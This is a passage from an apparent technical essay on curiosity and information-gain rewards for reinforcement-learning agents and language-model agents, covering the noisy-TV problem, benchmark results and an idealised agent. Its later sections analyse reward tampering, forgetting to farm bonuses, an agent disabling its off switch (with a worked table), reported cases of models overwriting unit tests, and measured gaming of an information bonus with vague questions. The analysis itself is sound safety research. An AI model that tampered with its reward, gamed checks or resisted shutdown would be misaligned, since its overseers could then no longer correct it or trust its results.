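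Many systems simplify the formula further and reward the agent for the variance of the networks' predictions. This leaves out how noisy the observation is. If the agent's uncertainty about an average outcome is Gaussian with variance $v$, and each observation has Gaussian noise of variance $\sigma^2$, one observation provides $\tfrac12\log_2(1+v/\sigma^2)$ bits of information about that average.

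| Experiment | $v$ | $\sigma^2$ | Expected squared error | Ensemble variance | Information gain (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean sensor | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0.50 |
| Noisy sensor | 4 | 100 | 104 | 4 | 0.03 |

An agent with a bonus for variance chooses the noisy sensor, although it would learn almost 18 times as much from one reading of the clean sensor. In the long run, the variance bonus still works better than a bonus for squared error, because the variance $v$ shrinks as the networks learn and the noise does not.

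Learning progress is another of Schmidhuber's proposals from 1991. The agent earns the amount by which a training step reduces its prediction error $e$:

$$b=e(s,a\mid\theta_{\text{old}})-e(s,a\mid\theta_{\text{new}}).$$

A curiosity bonus for improved prediction should be zero for static, since no amount of training makes static more predictable. Bachman, Sordoni and Trischler (2016), in *Towards Information-Seeking Agents*, built an early neural network with such a bonus, which uncovers an image piece by piece. It is rewarded for how much each piece improves its prediction of the whole image. This improvement is easy to measure for two reasons that don't apply to an agent exploring a maze: the image never changes, so there is no noise, and the designers have the complete image to score the prediction against.

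An agent rewarded for learning progress has to judge that progress from its own observations. If it measures the error before and after training on the same observation, it will favour noise. Suppose each training step moves the network's prediction a tenth of the way towards the value it has just seen, which cuts the absolute error on that observation by a tenth. The random pixel's average error is 0.5, so each look earns an average reward of 0.05, however long the training continues. A pixel that is always white also earns 0.05 at the first look, but only 0.006 after twenty. The random pixel keeps earning reward because the network fits each new value, which doesn't help it predict the next one. To measure real progress, the agent has to test the updated network on an observation it has not trained on.

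### When a network cannot separate noise from ignorance

The KL-KSA subtracts the noise exactly, because each of its candidate environments defines how random its percepts are. A neural network has to estimate the noise from its prediction errors, which also reflect what it hasn't yet learned.

Noise does little harm when it is equally strong everywhere, because it adds the same amount to the expected error of every action and the agent still prefers the places it knows least about. It causes problems when its strength depends on the state. Caron and colleagues illustrate this with an ensemble of networks fitted to a curve. When the middle of the curve was noisier than the rest, the entropy of the ensemble's predictions peaked there, but the estimated information gain stayed low because the networks already had plenty of data from that region.

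Mavor-Parker and colleagues train a network to predict the size of the noise as well as the next observation. Their Aleatoric Mapping Agent (AMA) receives

$$b=\lVert s'-f(s,a)\rVert^2-\lambda\,\Sigma(s,a),$$

where $\Sigma$ is the predicted variance and $\lambda$ is a constant. With $\lambda=1$ and a perfect $\Sigma$, only the ignorance would remain on average. But the network learns $\Sigma$ from its own errors. Early in training it may underestimate the noise and pay the agent for watching it. It may also attribute errors to noise that really come from ignorance, and then the agent loses interest in something it could have learned.

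Patterns that are too hard for the network to learn cause a more basic problem. A network that cannot work out a pseudorandom generator makes the same errors on its output as on pure noise, so a bonus for prediction error never runs out. Bonuses for ensemble disagreement and learning progress instead run out too early. Once every network in an ensemble makes the same vague prediction, the disagreement bonus disappears and the agent leaves, even though it has not discovered the generator's seed.

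Burda and colleagues warn that a poor learning algorithm, too simple a model or an incomplete view of the environment can have the same effect on a network as real randomness. For example, a lamp controlled by a switch in another room looks random to a network that cannot remember the switch.

Some designers accept this limit. Bhaskara and Wang (2026), in *Curiosity-Critic*, pay the agent its current error minus an estimate of the error that will remain when training has finished:

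$$b=e(s,a\mid\theta)-c(s,a).$$

A second network, the critic $c$, learns this estimate. The remaining error includes patterns that the first network is too small to learn, and Bhaskara and Wang consider it efficient to ignore them. That is probably true for training a particular network, but such an agent seeks what its own network can learn, so a bigger network would lead it to seek different things.

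Caron and colleagues prove that an information-gain bonus fades to zero as data accumulates. The proof requires the network's prior to give weight to models close to the truth, and assumes Gaussian noise of constant strength. They also derive how fast this happens for a common statistical model, the Gaussian process, if the agent does not choose its data. With $n$ observations, $d$ input dimensions and a smoothness of $\alpha$, the rate is

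$$n^{-1/(2+d/\alpha)}.$$

For a smoothness of 2, reducing the bound tenfold takes a thousand times as much data in two dimensions and ten million times as much in ten. An agent that chooses its observations well may learn faster. Even so, a curiosity bonus that fades in the limit may fade too late to stop a robot with many sensors from wasting most of its training on noise.

### Tests in noisy worlds

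When a trained agent watches static, the cause may be its curiosity bonus or a failure to learn a better policy. *When Do Intrinsic Rewards Lead to Exploration?* (Viteri, Gomezjurado Gonzalez and Barrett, 2026) rules out the second cause by calculating the best policy exactly. The agent in the paper has a machine with an alarm that will ring once after an unknown delay, or never. At the start, the agent must choose between two permanent modes. Inspection mode reveals whether the alarm will ever ring, then switches off a display. In play mode, the display stays on and responds to the agent's button presses with partly random symbols whose probabilities the agent already knows.

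Every optimal policy for the Shannon or Square utility skips the inspection, whatever the discount factor, while every optimal policy for discounted information gain inspects first. Without a discount, the preference for inspection disappears, because an agent that waits for the alarm also gains 2 bits in total.

Viteri and colleagues also found that a bonus for changed beliefs has to measure the change in the right way. In another example, an agent can learn either four random bits at once or three of them one after another. Information gain scores these options at 4 and 3 bits. A bonus that adds up the absolute changes in the agent's probabilities gives 1.875 for learning all four bits at once, but 1 for each of the three separate bits, or 3 in total. The agent therefore prefers to learn three bits rather than four.

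Trained agents follow the theory less closely. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) proposes a bonus called Learning Progress Monitoring (LPM). A second network predicts what the main network's error would have been before its last update, and the bonus is this prediction minus the current error, both on a logarithmic scale. The main network has not yet trained on the observation used to measure its current error, so memorising static does not raise the bonus.

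Hou and colleagues compared bonuses in a standard control problem in which a weak car must rock its way out of a valley. They added an action that freezes the car and replaces its sensor readings with random numbers. The table shows the share of 100 combinations of position and speed that each agent visited, averaged over five runs.

| Bonus | Without noise | With noise | Relative drop |
|---|---|---|---|
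| Prediction error (Pathak's features) | 90.9% | 12.8% | 85.9% |
| Error minus estimated noise (AMA) | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60.0% |
| Random network distillation | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38.5% |
| Ensemble variance | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33.1% |
| Learning progress (LPM) | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12.4% |

Part of each drop may be unrelated to an attraction to noise, since the car cannot reach new states while it is frozen. The difference between LPM and the ensemble in the noisy version is also small compared with the standard deviation across LPM's runs, which was almost 15 percentage points. But the agent rewarded for prediction error fell from near the top of the ranking to the bottom.

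When noise was present, LPM also explored the most in a maze with 2,176 reachable positions. It reached 1,434 of them when the maze had a wall of flickering pixels, and 1,340 when standing still brought up a random photograph. It had the best results in four of six Atari games with a similar source of random photographs.

The theory behind LPM is weaker than these results. Hou and colleagues prove that the bonus is at least a constant times the information gain, and that under certain conditions the bonus is zero exactly when the gain is zero. They describe this as a monotone relationship, but a lower bound does not rule out a large bonus for a small gain. The proof also assumes independent Gaussian noise, an assumption that random photographs do not meet.

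Learning progress did much worse in a test by Bhaskara and Wang. Their world is a 30-by-30 grid where each cell shows a pattern of 200 black or white pixels. Each cell's pattern is fixed in the left half of the grid, while the pixels in the right half are random at every visit. The agent starts on the noisy side of the border and explores for 35,000 steps. Its score is its final prediction error in the learnable half.

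| Bonus | Final error (mean of five runs) |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| Random network distillation, from the pixels | 6.84 |
| Visit count | 5.59 |
| One-step learning progress | 2.94 |
| None (random movement) | 2.35 |
| Random network distillation, from the cell's coordinates | 2.22 |
| Error minus the critic's estimate | 1.86 |
| Error minus the true noise | 1.74 |

A network that guesses 0.5 for every pixel gets an error of 7.07, so the prediction-error agent ended up with no useful knowledge of the learnable half. It had moved to the noisy half within a few thousand steps and stayed there.

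The agent rewarded for one-step learning progress did worse than random movement. Bhaskara and Wang attribute this to how unreliable it is to judge progress from a single observation. One-step learning progress also measures the error twice on the same observation, which gives it the bias towards memorised noise that LPM avoids. This agent still learned far more than the one rewarded for prediction error, so the bias must be weaker than in the single-pixel example, where noise always earns at least as much reward as a learnable pattern.

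In both comparisons, the method that did best was the researchers' own. Bhaskara and Wang acknowledge that they have tested their method only in this grid. Random movement also does well there, because the agent starts next to the learnable half and nothing blocks its way.

The distinction between the Shannon-KSA and the KL-KSA correctly predicts that the bonus for raw prediction error performs worst in both tables, but it predicts the order of the rest poorly. AMA subtracts noise, as the KL-KSA does, yet it lost more of its coverage than random network distillation, which does not. Random network distillation went from better than random movement to nearly useless when its input changed from coordinates to pixels. The ideal theory has no equivalent choice of input, since its agents always use the whole percept.

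The grid also gives some idea of how much worse an agent does when a network has to estimate the noise. The agent that knew the true noise spent 95.3 per cent of its last 5,000 steps in the learnable half, while the one that relied on its critic spent 70.9 per cent there and one that moved at random spent 42.6 per cent.

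## What trained systems keep of the ideal agent's incentives

A network that has to estimate noise explores less efficiently than an agent that knows the noise exactly. Other results about the ideal agent depend on assumptions that don't hold for a network at all. For example, the KL-KSA doesn't falsify its percepts because its utility depends on its beliefs, which in the theory change only when it updates on a percept using Bayes' rule. But a program computes a trained system's curiosity bonus from stored weights and data, so anything that can change the program, the weights or the data can change the bonus.

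### A bonus within the agent's reach

The delusion box alters percepts, but Ring and Orseau also mention a more direct shortcut, in which an agent reprograms the hardware that delivers its reward. A planner that values the size of its curiosity bonus is a reward-seeker, so it has the same reason to tamper with that hardware.

The planner's reason to tamper with its curiosity bonus grows stronger as it learns. If the bonus ranges from 0 to 1, let $p$ be the probability the planner gives to tampering being possible, and $r$ the average bonus it expects from honest exploration. Trying to set the bonus to 1 has an expected value of at least $p$ per step, so the planner tampers once $p>r$. A robot that earns an average reward of 0.5 for sorting parcels would have to be more than 50 per cent sure that tampering is possible. But a curiosity bonus fades as the world becomes familiar, and once $r$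 has fallen to 0.01, a 2 per cent chance of success is enough. A penalty for failed attempts would raise this threshold.

Whether a planner values the bonus number itself depends on how it scores its plans. Suppose one plan is to fix the bonus at 1 by overwriting the memory cell that holds it. If the planner has learned to predict the bonus directly, this plan gets the highest possible score. If it predicts only what it would observe, and uses its present networks to calculate the bonus from those predictions, the plan scores close to 0, because all the networks make the same prediction about what the cell will contain.

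The second design meets Everitt's condition for harmless self-modification, since it evaluates future outcomes with its current utility function. Plan2Explore works roughly this way, using the disagreement among its ensemble's models to plan. Two robots with the same bonus formula can therefore have opposite incentives about whether to tamper with it.

### Forgetting and self-made surprise

A system can also raise its bonus without editing the number directly, by making its own predictor worse. Suppose a network predicts the brightness of the walls with a single weight, and each look moves this weight a tenth of the way towards the brightness the agent sees. One room is white (1) and the other is black (0). An agent that stays in the white room soon predicts its brightness well and gets almost no further bonus.

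An agent that alternates between the rooms, taking twenty looks in each, eventually enters each room with an error of 0.89 and leaves with an error of 0.11. A bonus for learning progress then gives it 0.78 per visit forever, although there are only two facts to learn. The bonus measures progress only on what the agent currently sees, so forgetting the other room doesn't reduce it. Real networks have many more weights, but training on new data can overwrite older knowledge in them too. An agent with access to its predictor could get the same result faster by scrambling the weights, which would let it learn everything again.

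An agent can also run calculations whose results its network cannot predict, such as the distant digits of π, and a bonus for prediction error would keep rewarding it for them. Bonuses for ensemble disagreement or learning progress would eventually stop for such calculations, but the agent could still earn them by generating data that its network can learn. For example, it could fill a table with ten pseudorandom numbers, observe the table until its network had learned them, and then generate another table.

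Whether this is a fault depends on what the designer wanted. Mathematicians also spend years working out what follows from known axioms, but a robot meant to map a warehouse would be wasting its time doing this. The maze and Atari experiments do not show how readily a trained system would find such tricks, because none of them let the agent change its own predictor.

### How far ahead the system looks

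The KL-KSA protects itself and acquires instruments because it values information it will gain many steps later. For example, an agent with three steps left, whose operator may switch it off after the first, can use that first step to run a test or to disable the switch. The table shows the value of each choice if shutdown is certain unless the agent disables the switch, and the agent has no test results yet.

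| Steps the agent counts | Disable the switch (bits) | Run the test (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.531 |
| 2 | 0.531 | 0.531 |
| 3 | 0.742 | 0.531 |

An agent that counts only one or two steps never gains by disabling the switch. The incentive appears when it counts all three.

Policies trained on short episodes resemble the agent in the upper rows. Training cannot credit an action with anything that happens after the episode ends, so if every episode lasts two steps, the bonus never favours disabling the switch. Episode length limits what training reinforces, but not everything the policy may do later. If securing access early increases reward within a fifty-step episode, the policy may learn to do it and keep doing it in a job that lasts for months.

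Many systems receive the bonus only during training. Afterwards, they continue the behaviour that used to earn it. A robot that learned to open unfamiliar doors may keep opening doors in a building it already knows. It is closer to the simpleton that always runs the test than to the KL-KSA, which stops when it has nothing left to learn. The bonus gives such a robot a tendency to resist shutdown only if resisting, or something like it, earned more of the bonus during training.

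A model-based planner that maximises the bonus while it acts is the trained system most like the KL-KSA. The theory's conclusions about survival and instruments apply to it within its planning horizon, provided that its model represents shutdown correctly, which may be hard to achieve. If no one ever pressed the off switch during training, the networks in its ensemble may predict different outcomes, and the planner might press the switch to find out what happens.

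### Whether a system trained on a reward pursues it

A system that learned from a reward, without an explicit planner, may not pursue the reward itself. Training makes the actions that preceded a high reward more likely, but the network may never receive the reward as an input. Many different dispositions would have earned the same reward. For example, an agent that learned to explore mazes might head for doorways, and it would then not seek out a memory cell it had never encountered.

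However, varied training should favour systems that can predict what will earn reward in unfamiliar situations, because they do better than systems with fixed habits. Kim and Lee show that, in the limit, an agent can do this without planning. Their agent, AIQI, predicts the total reward over a fixed number of future steps for each available action, without simulating its environment. It then takes the action with the highest prediction, except that with a small fixed probability it picks an action at random.

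Kim and Lee prove that AIQI's value comes within a small margin of the best achievable if its candidate predictors include the correct one. The reward could be a curiosity bonus computed by a program, in which case AIQI would end up near the highest bonus still available to it, including by tampering if that produced the largest bonus.

The proof doesn't bound the time needed, which could be impractically long. Suppose AIQI has ten actions and picks one at random one time in a hundred, so each action has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being chosen at random. A five-step procedure for tampering would then come up by chance once in $10^{15}$ attempts, or once in about 30,000 years at a thousand attempts per second.

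Language models search less blindly, because they have been trained on a great deal of text about how programs and tests work. *LLMs Gaming Verifiers* (2026) cites reports of models trained by reinforcement learning that overwrote unit tests, replaced scoring functions or ended programs early to pass without solving the task. These reports make tampering with a computed bonus much more plausible than the calculation for AIQI suggests. They do not settle the argument, since a model may repeat a trick that was rewarded before without having the score as its goal. Better evidence would be a model that looked for an unfamiliar scoring mechanism and altered it, even though it had never been rewarded for doing anything similar.

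The disagreement matters less to a designer than it seems to, because if tampering happens even once during training and is rewarded, training will make it more common, whatever the system's goals are.

### Approximating the ideal agent

These differences might shrink as computers become more powerful. Leike and Hutter proved that, given a finite horizon, limit-computable policies can come arbitrarily close to the best one, and their proof covers both the KL-KSA and the Shannon-KSA. A program can run all candidate environments in parallel and add a candidate's weight to its estimate whenever that candidate reproduces the history. It can then use these estimates to calculate the value of each plan, and its choice of action eventually settles on one that is close to the best.

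Leike and Hutter compare such a program to an anytime algorithm. One can stop it at any moment and get a preliminary answer. That answer will be close to the correct one if the program has run for long enough, but nobody knows how long that is. A candidate that has produced nothing after a million steps may still reproduce the history on the next step, which would change every prediction.

No general formula could supply the missing time limit for the predictions. Leike and Hutter show this for a universal predictor of sequences of zeros and ones. If its probabilities were computable to any desired accuracy, a short program could compute them and always output the symbol to which the predictor assigned the lower probability. The predictor would then assign the first $t$ symbols a probability of at most $2^{-t}$. But that program is also one of the predictor's candidates, so the probability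 can never fall below the program's weight. If that weight is $2^{-100}$, the two bounds contradict each other after 101 symbols.

The exactly optimal policies may be even harder to compute. Leike and Hutter's upper bound places them at most one level above limit-computable problems, and at that level an ordinary computer may never converge on the answer. Part of the difficulty is that two plans may have equal value, and no finite calculation can confirm that they do. Leike and Hutter leave open whether this bound can be improved, but expect that it can't.

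Training a network adjusts one set of weights to reduce its errors and does not search through all programs. The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect that training a larger network for longer will produce a KL-KSA. Even the program in the proof may behave like an agent with too few candidates if it is stopped early.

Some of the ideal agent's incentives would remain if it considered far fewer hypotheses. A planner that does exact Bayesian calculations with only a hundred hypotheses would still ignore static to which they all assign the same probabilities, though it might never learn to predict the world correctly.

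### Language models that earn rewards for information

Researchers have recently begun to reward language-model agents for gaining information as they search the web, use tools or question a user. A common training method has the model attempt the same task several times and reinforces the attempts that score above the group's average. If all attempts get the same score, none is reinforced. Kong, Zhang and colleagues (2026) found in *InfoPO* that this happened in 76 per cent of groups early in training on a customer-service benchmark.

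Rewarding the final result also does not reliably teach a model to gather information. *On Information Self-Locking in Reinforcement Learning for Active Reasoning of LLM agents* (2026) describes agents whose rewards rose during training while they gathered no more information than before. Informative questions were much more closely linked to success when stronger methods of updating beliefs were applied to the same questions and answers. The agents had been asking useful questions without using the answers, so training did little to reinforce those questions. AIXI would not have this problem, because it updates its beliefs perfectly.

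*Information Gain-based Policy Optimization* (Wang, Dai and colleagues, 2025) addresses the lack of feedback during a search, before the final answer. According to *A²TGPO* (2026), the reward for each turn is the change in the probability that the model gives to the correct answer. Wang et al. add these rewards to the one for the final result, and report higher accuracy than strong baselines and better use of training data.

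In a game of Twenty Questions with sixteen equally likely words, a question that splits the words in half doubles the probability of the right word, whatever the answer, so this bonus is 1 bit. For a question about a single word, the bonus is 4 bits one time in sixteen and 0.09 bits otherwise, which averages 0.34 bits. These averages equal the expected information gains that the KL-KSA would calculate, provided the model's beliefs are accurate. The match covers only information about the secret word, whereas the KL-KSA would also seek information about the player who chose it.

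Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, trained small Qwen3 models on this game. Their bonus is the increase in the log probability the model gives the secret word. The larger model, with four billion parameters, found 33.7 per cent of the words in a held-out test after training with this bonus, 24.4 per cent after training on results alone, and 13.3 per cent before any reinforcement learning. DeepSeek-V3.2, which is more than a hundred times larger, found 14.4 per cent. The model trained with the bonus also repeated itself less and needed fewer questions.

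Their bonus allows a version of the forgetting trick. It is cut off at zero, so it rewards increases in belief but does not penalise decreases. If a confusing exchange lowers the probability of the right word from 0.5 to 0.25 and the next one restores it, the model receives a bonus of one bit even though it ends where it began. Without the cut-off, the loss and the gain would cancel. Auzina and colleagues nevertheless got their most stable training with the cut-off. They also penalise repeated questions and long games, which makes the trick less rewarding, and the fall in the number of questions suggests that their models did not rely on it. Giving the bonus too much weight harmed training.

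The finished system cannot use this bonus, because computing it requires the secret word. Auzina and colleagues once used it to choose actions. At each turn they generated eight questions and asked the one that most increased the model's belief in the secret word. Success rates rose, but they note that no real user could supply the answer in advance.

### Paying for answers that change the next action

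Kong and colleagues do not need a known answer. They compare the probability of the model's next action given the user's reply with its probability when "No information found." replaces the reply. The bonus is the difference between the two log probabilities, averaged over the words of that action. It rewards only information that affects what the model does next, which is closer to how a reward-seeker values information than to how the KL-KSA does.

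Kong and colleagues' theory supports such a bonus only for as much information as the task needs. They prove that a model needs a minimum amount of information to identify what a user wants. With sixteen equally likely wishes and a success rate of 90 per cent, the minimum is 3.14 bits.

They combined the bonus with the task reward and reduced the bonus's weight whenever the scores within a group differed enough to learn from. The table gives the average over thirteen measures from three benchmarks, for two models.

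| Training | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3-4B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.267 | 0.326 |
| Information bonus only | 0.312 | 0.319 |
| Both, without the adjustable weight | 0.400 | 0.425 |
| Both, with the adjustable weight | 0.455 | 0.481 |

The models trained on information alone are the closest here to pure knowledge-seekers, and they did little or no better than untrained models. The full method beat the strongest competing training method on both models, which scored 0.410 and 0.416.

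Kong and colleagues also looked for gaming. A model might ask vague questions, such as "Could you tell me more?", because long replies greatly change its next action without supplying what the task needs. The researchers compared vague questions with targeted ones that ask for specific information, such as an order number.

| | Adjustable weight | No adjustable weight |
|---|---|---|
| Targeted questions among the best-paid tenth of turns | 58.8% | 32.3% |
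| Vague questions among the best-paid tenth of turns | 12.4% | 31.2% |
| Average bonus for a targeted question | 0.359 | 0.241 |
| Average bonus for a vague question | 0.203 | 0.272 |
| Turns per conversation | 10.4 | 13.5 |

Without the adjustable weight, vague questions earned more reward than targeted ones, and conversations became longer. This is a measured case of a system earning an information bonus in a way its designers did not want, though it is mild compared with rewriting a reward register.

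The formula has other weaknesses that this test does not cover. Kong and colleagues prove that the average bonus equals the mutual information between the reply and the next action. Their proof compares the real reply with an average over possible replies, but the program compares it with the fixed text. Suppose a user always answers "yes" to "Shall I go on?", and the model then continues with probability 0.9, compared with 0.3 after the fixed text. The reply carries no information, but if continuing takes a single word, the average bonus for the question is 1.15 bits.

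The model could also increase its bonus by copying noise, although noise that it ignores has no effect. If a reply contains one of 256 random codes and the model repeats the code in its next message, the two messages share 8 bits of information, whether or not the code is useful.

### Caps, frozen models and short-sighted credit

Several designers limit such bonuses. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* (2026) rewards each new piece of information that a question elicits, but caps the reward per question and penalises long conversations. *CDE* (2025) gives a model a bonus for writing answers to which it assigns low probability, which directly rewards surprise that the model itself produces. Because the model might learn to write improbable nonsense, the method caps the bonus at a fixed fraction of the ordinary reward.

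Another precaution is to calculate the bonus with a frozen copy of the model instead of the model being trained. *CIGPO* (2026) measures information gain this way, so the reward does not drift as the model changes, and the model cannot raise its bonus by forgetting. *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* (2026) does the same for novelty and gives the bonus only when the final answer is correct. However, the frozen copy does not learn, so the same unusual phrasing can receive the bonus repeatedly. The result is a fixed preference for certain kinds of text, which has little in common with the KL-KSA's curiosity.

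Most of these bonuses also have too short a horizon to create the incentives for survival and control. Auzina and colleagues, like Kong and colleagues, credit each turn only with the information it directly elicits. In the example of the neighbour's better instrument, fetching it would earn no bonus, because the information arrives one turn later. The reward for completing the task can still favour such preparations. *Don't Guess, Ask Wisely* adds an estimate of what a question will lead to later, which would give the information bonus itself a longer horizon.

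A search found no report of a language model altering the program or the frozen copy that computes its information bonus. The models in these experiments had little opportunity to do so, because they could only send messages and use the tools of a simulated task, and separate training software calculated the bonus.
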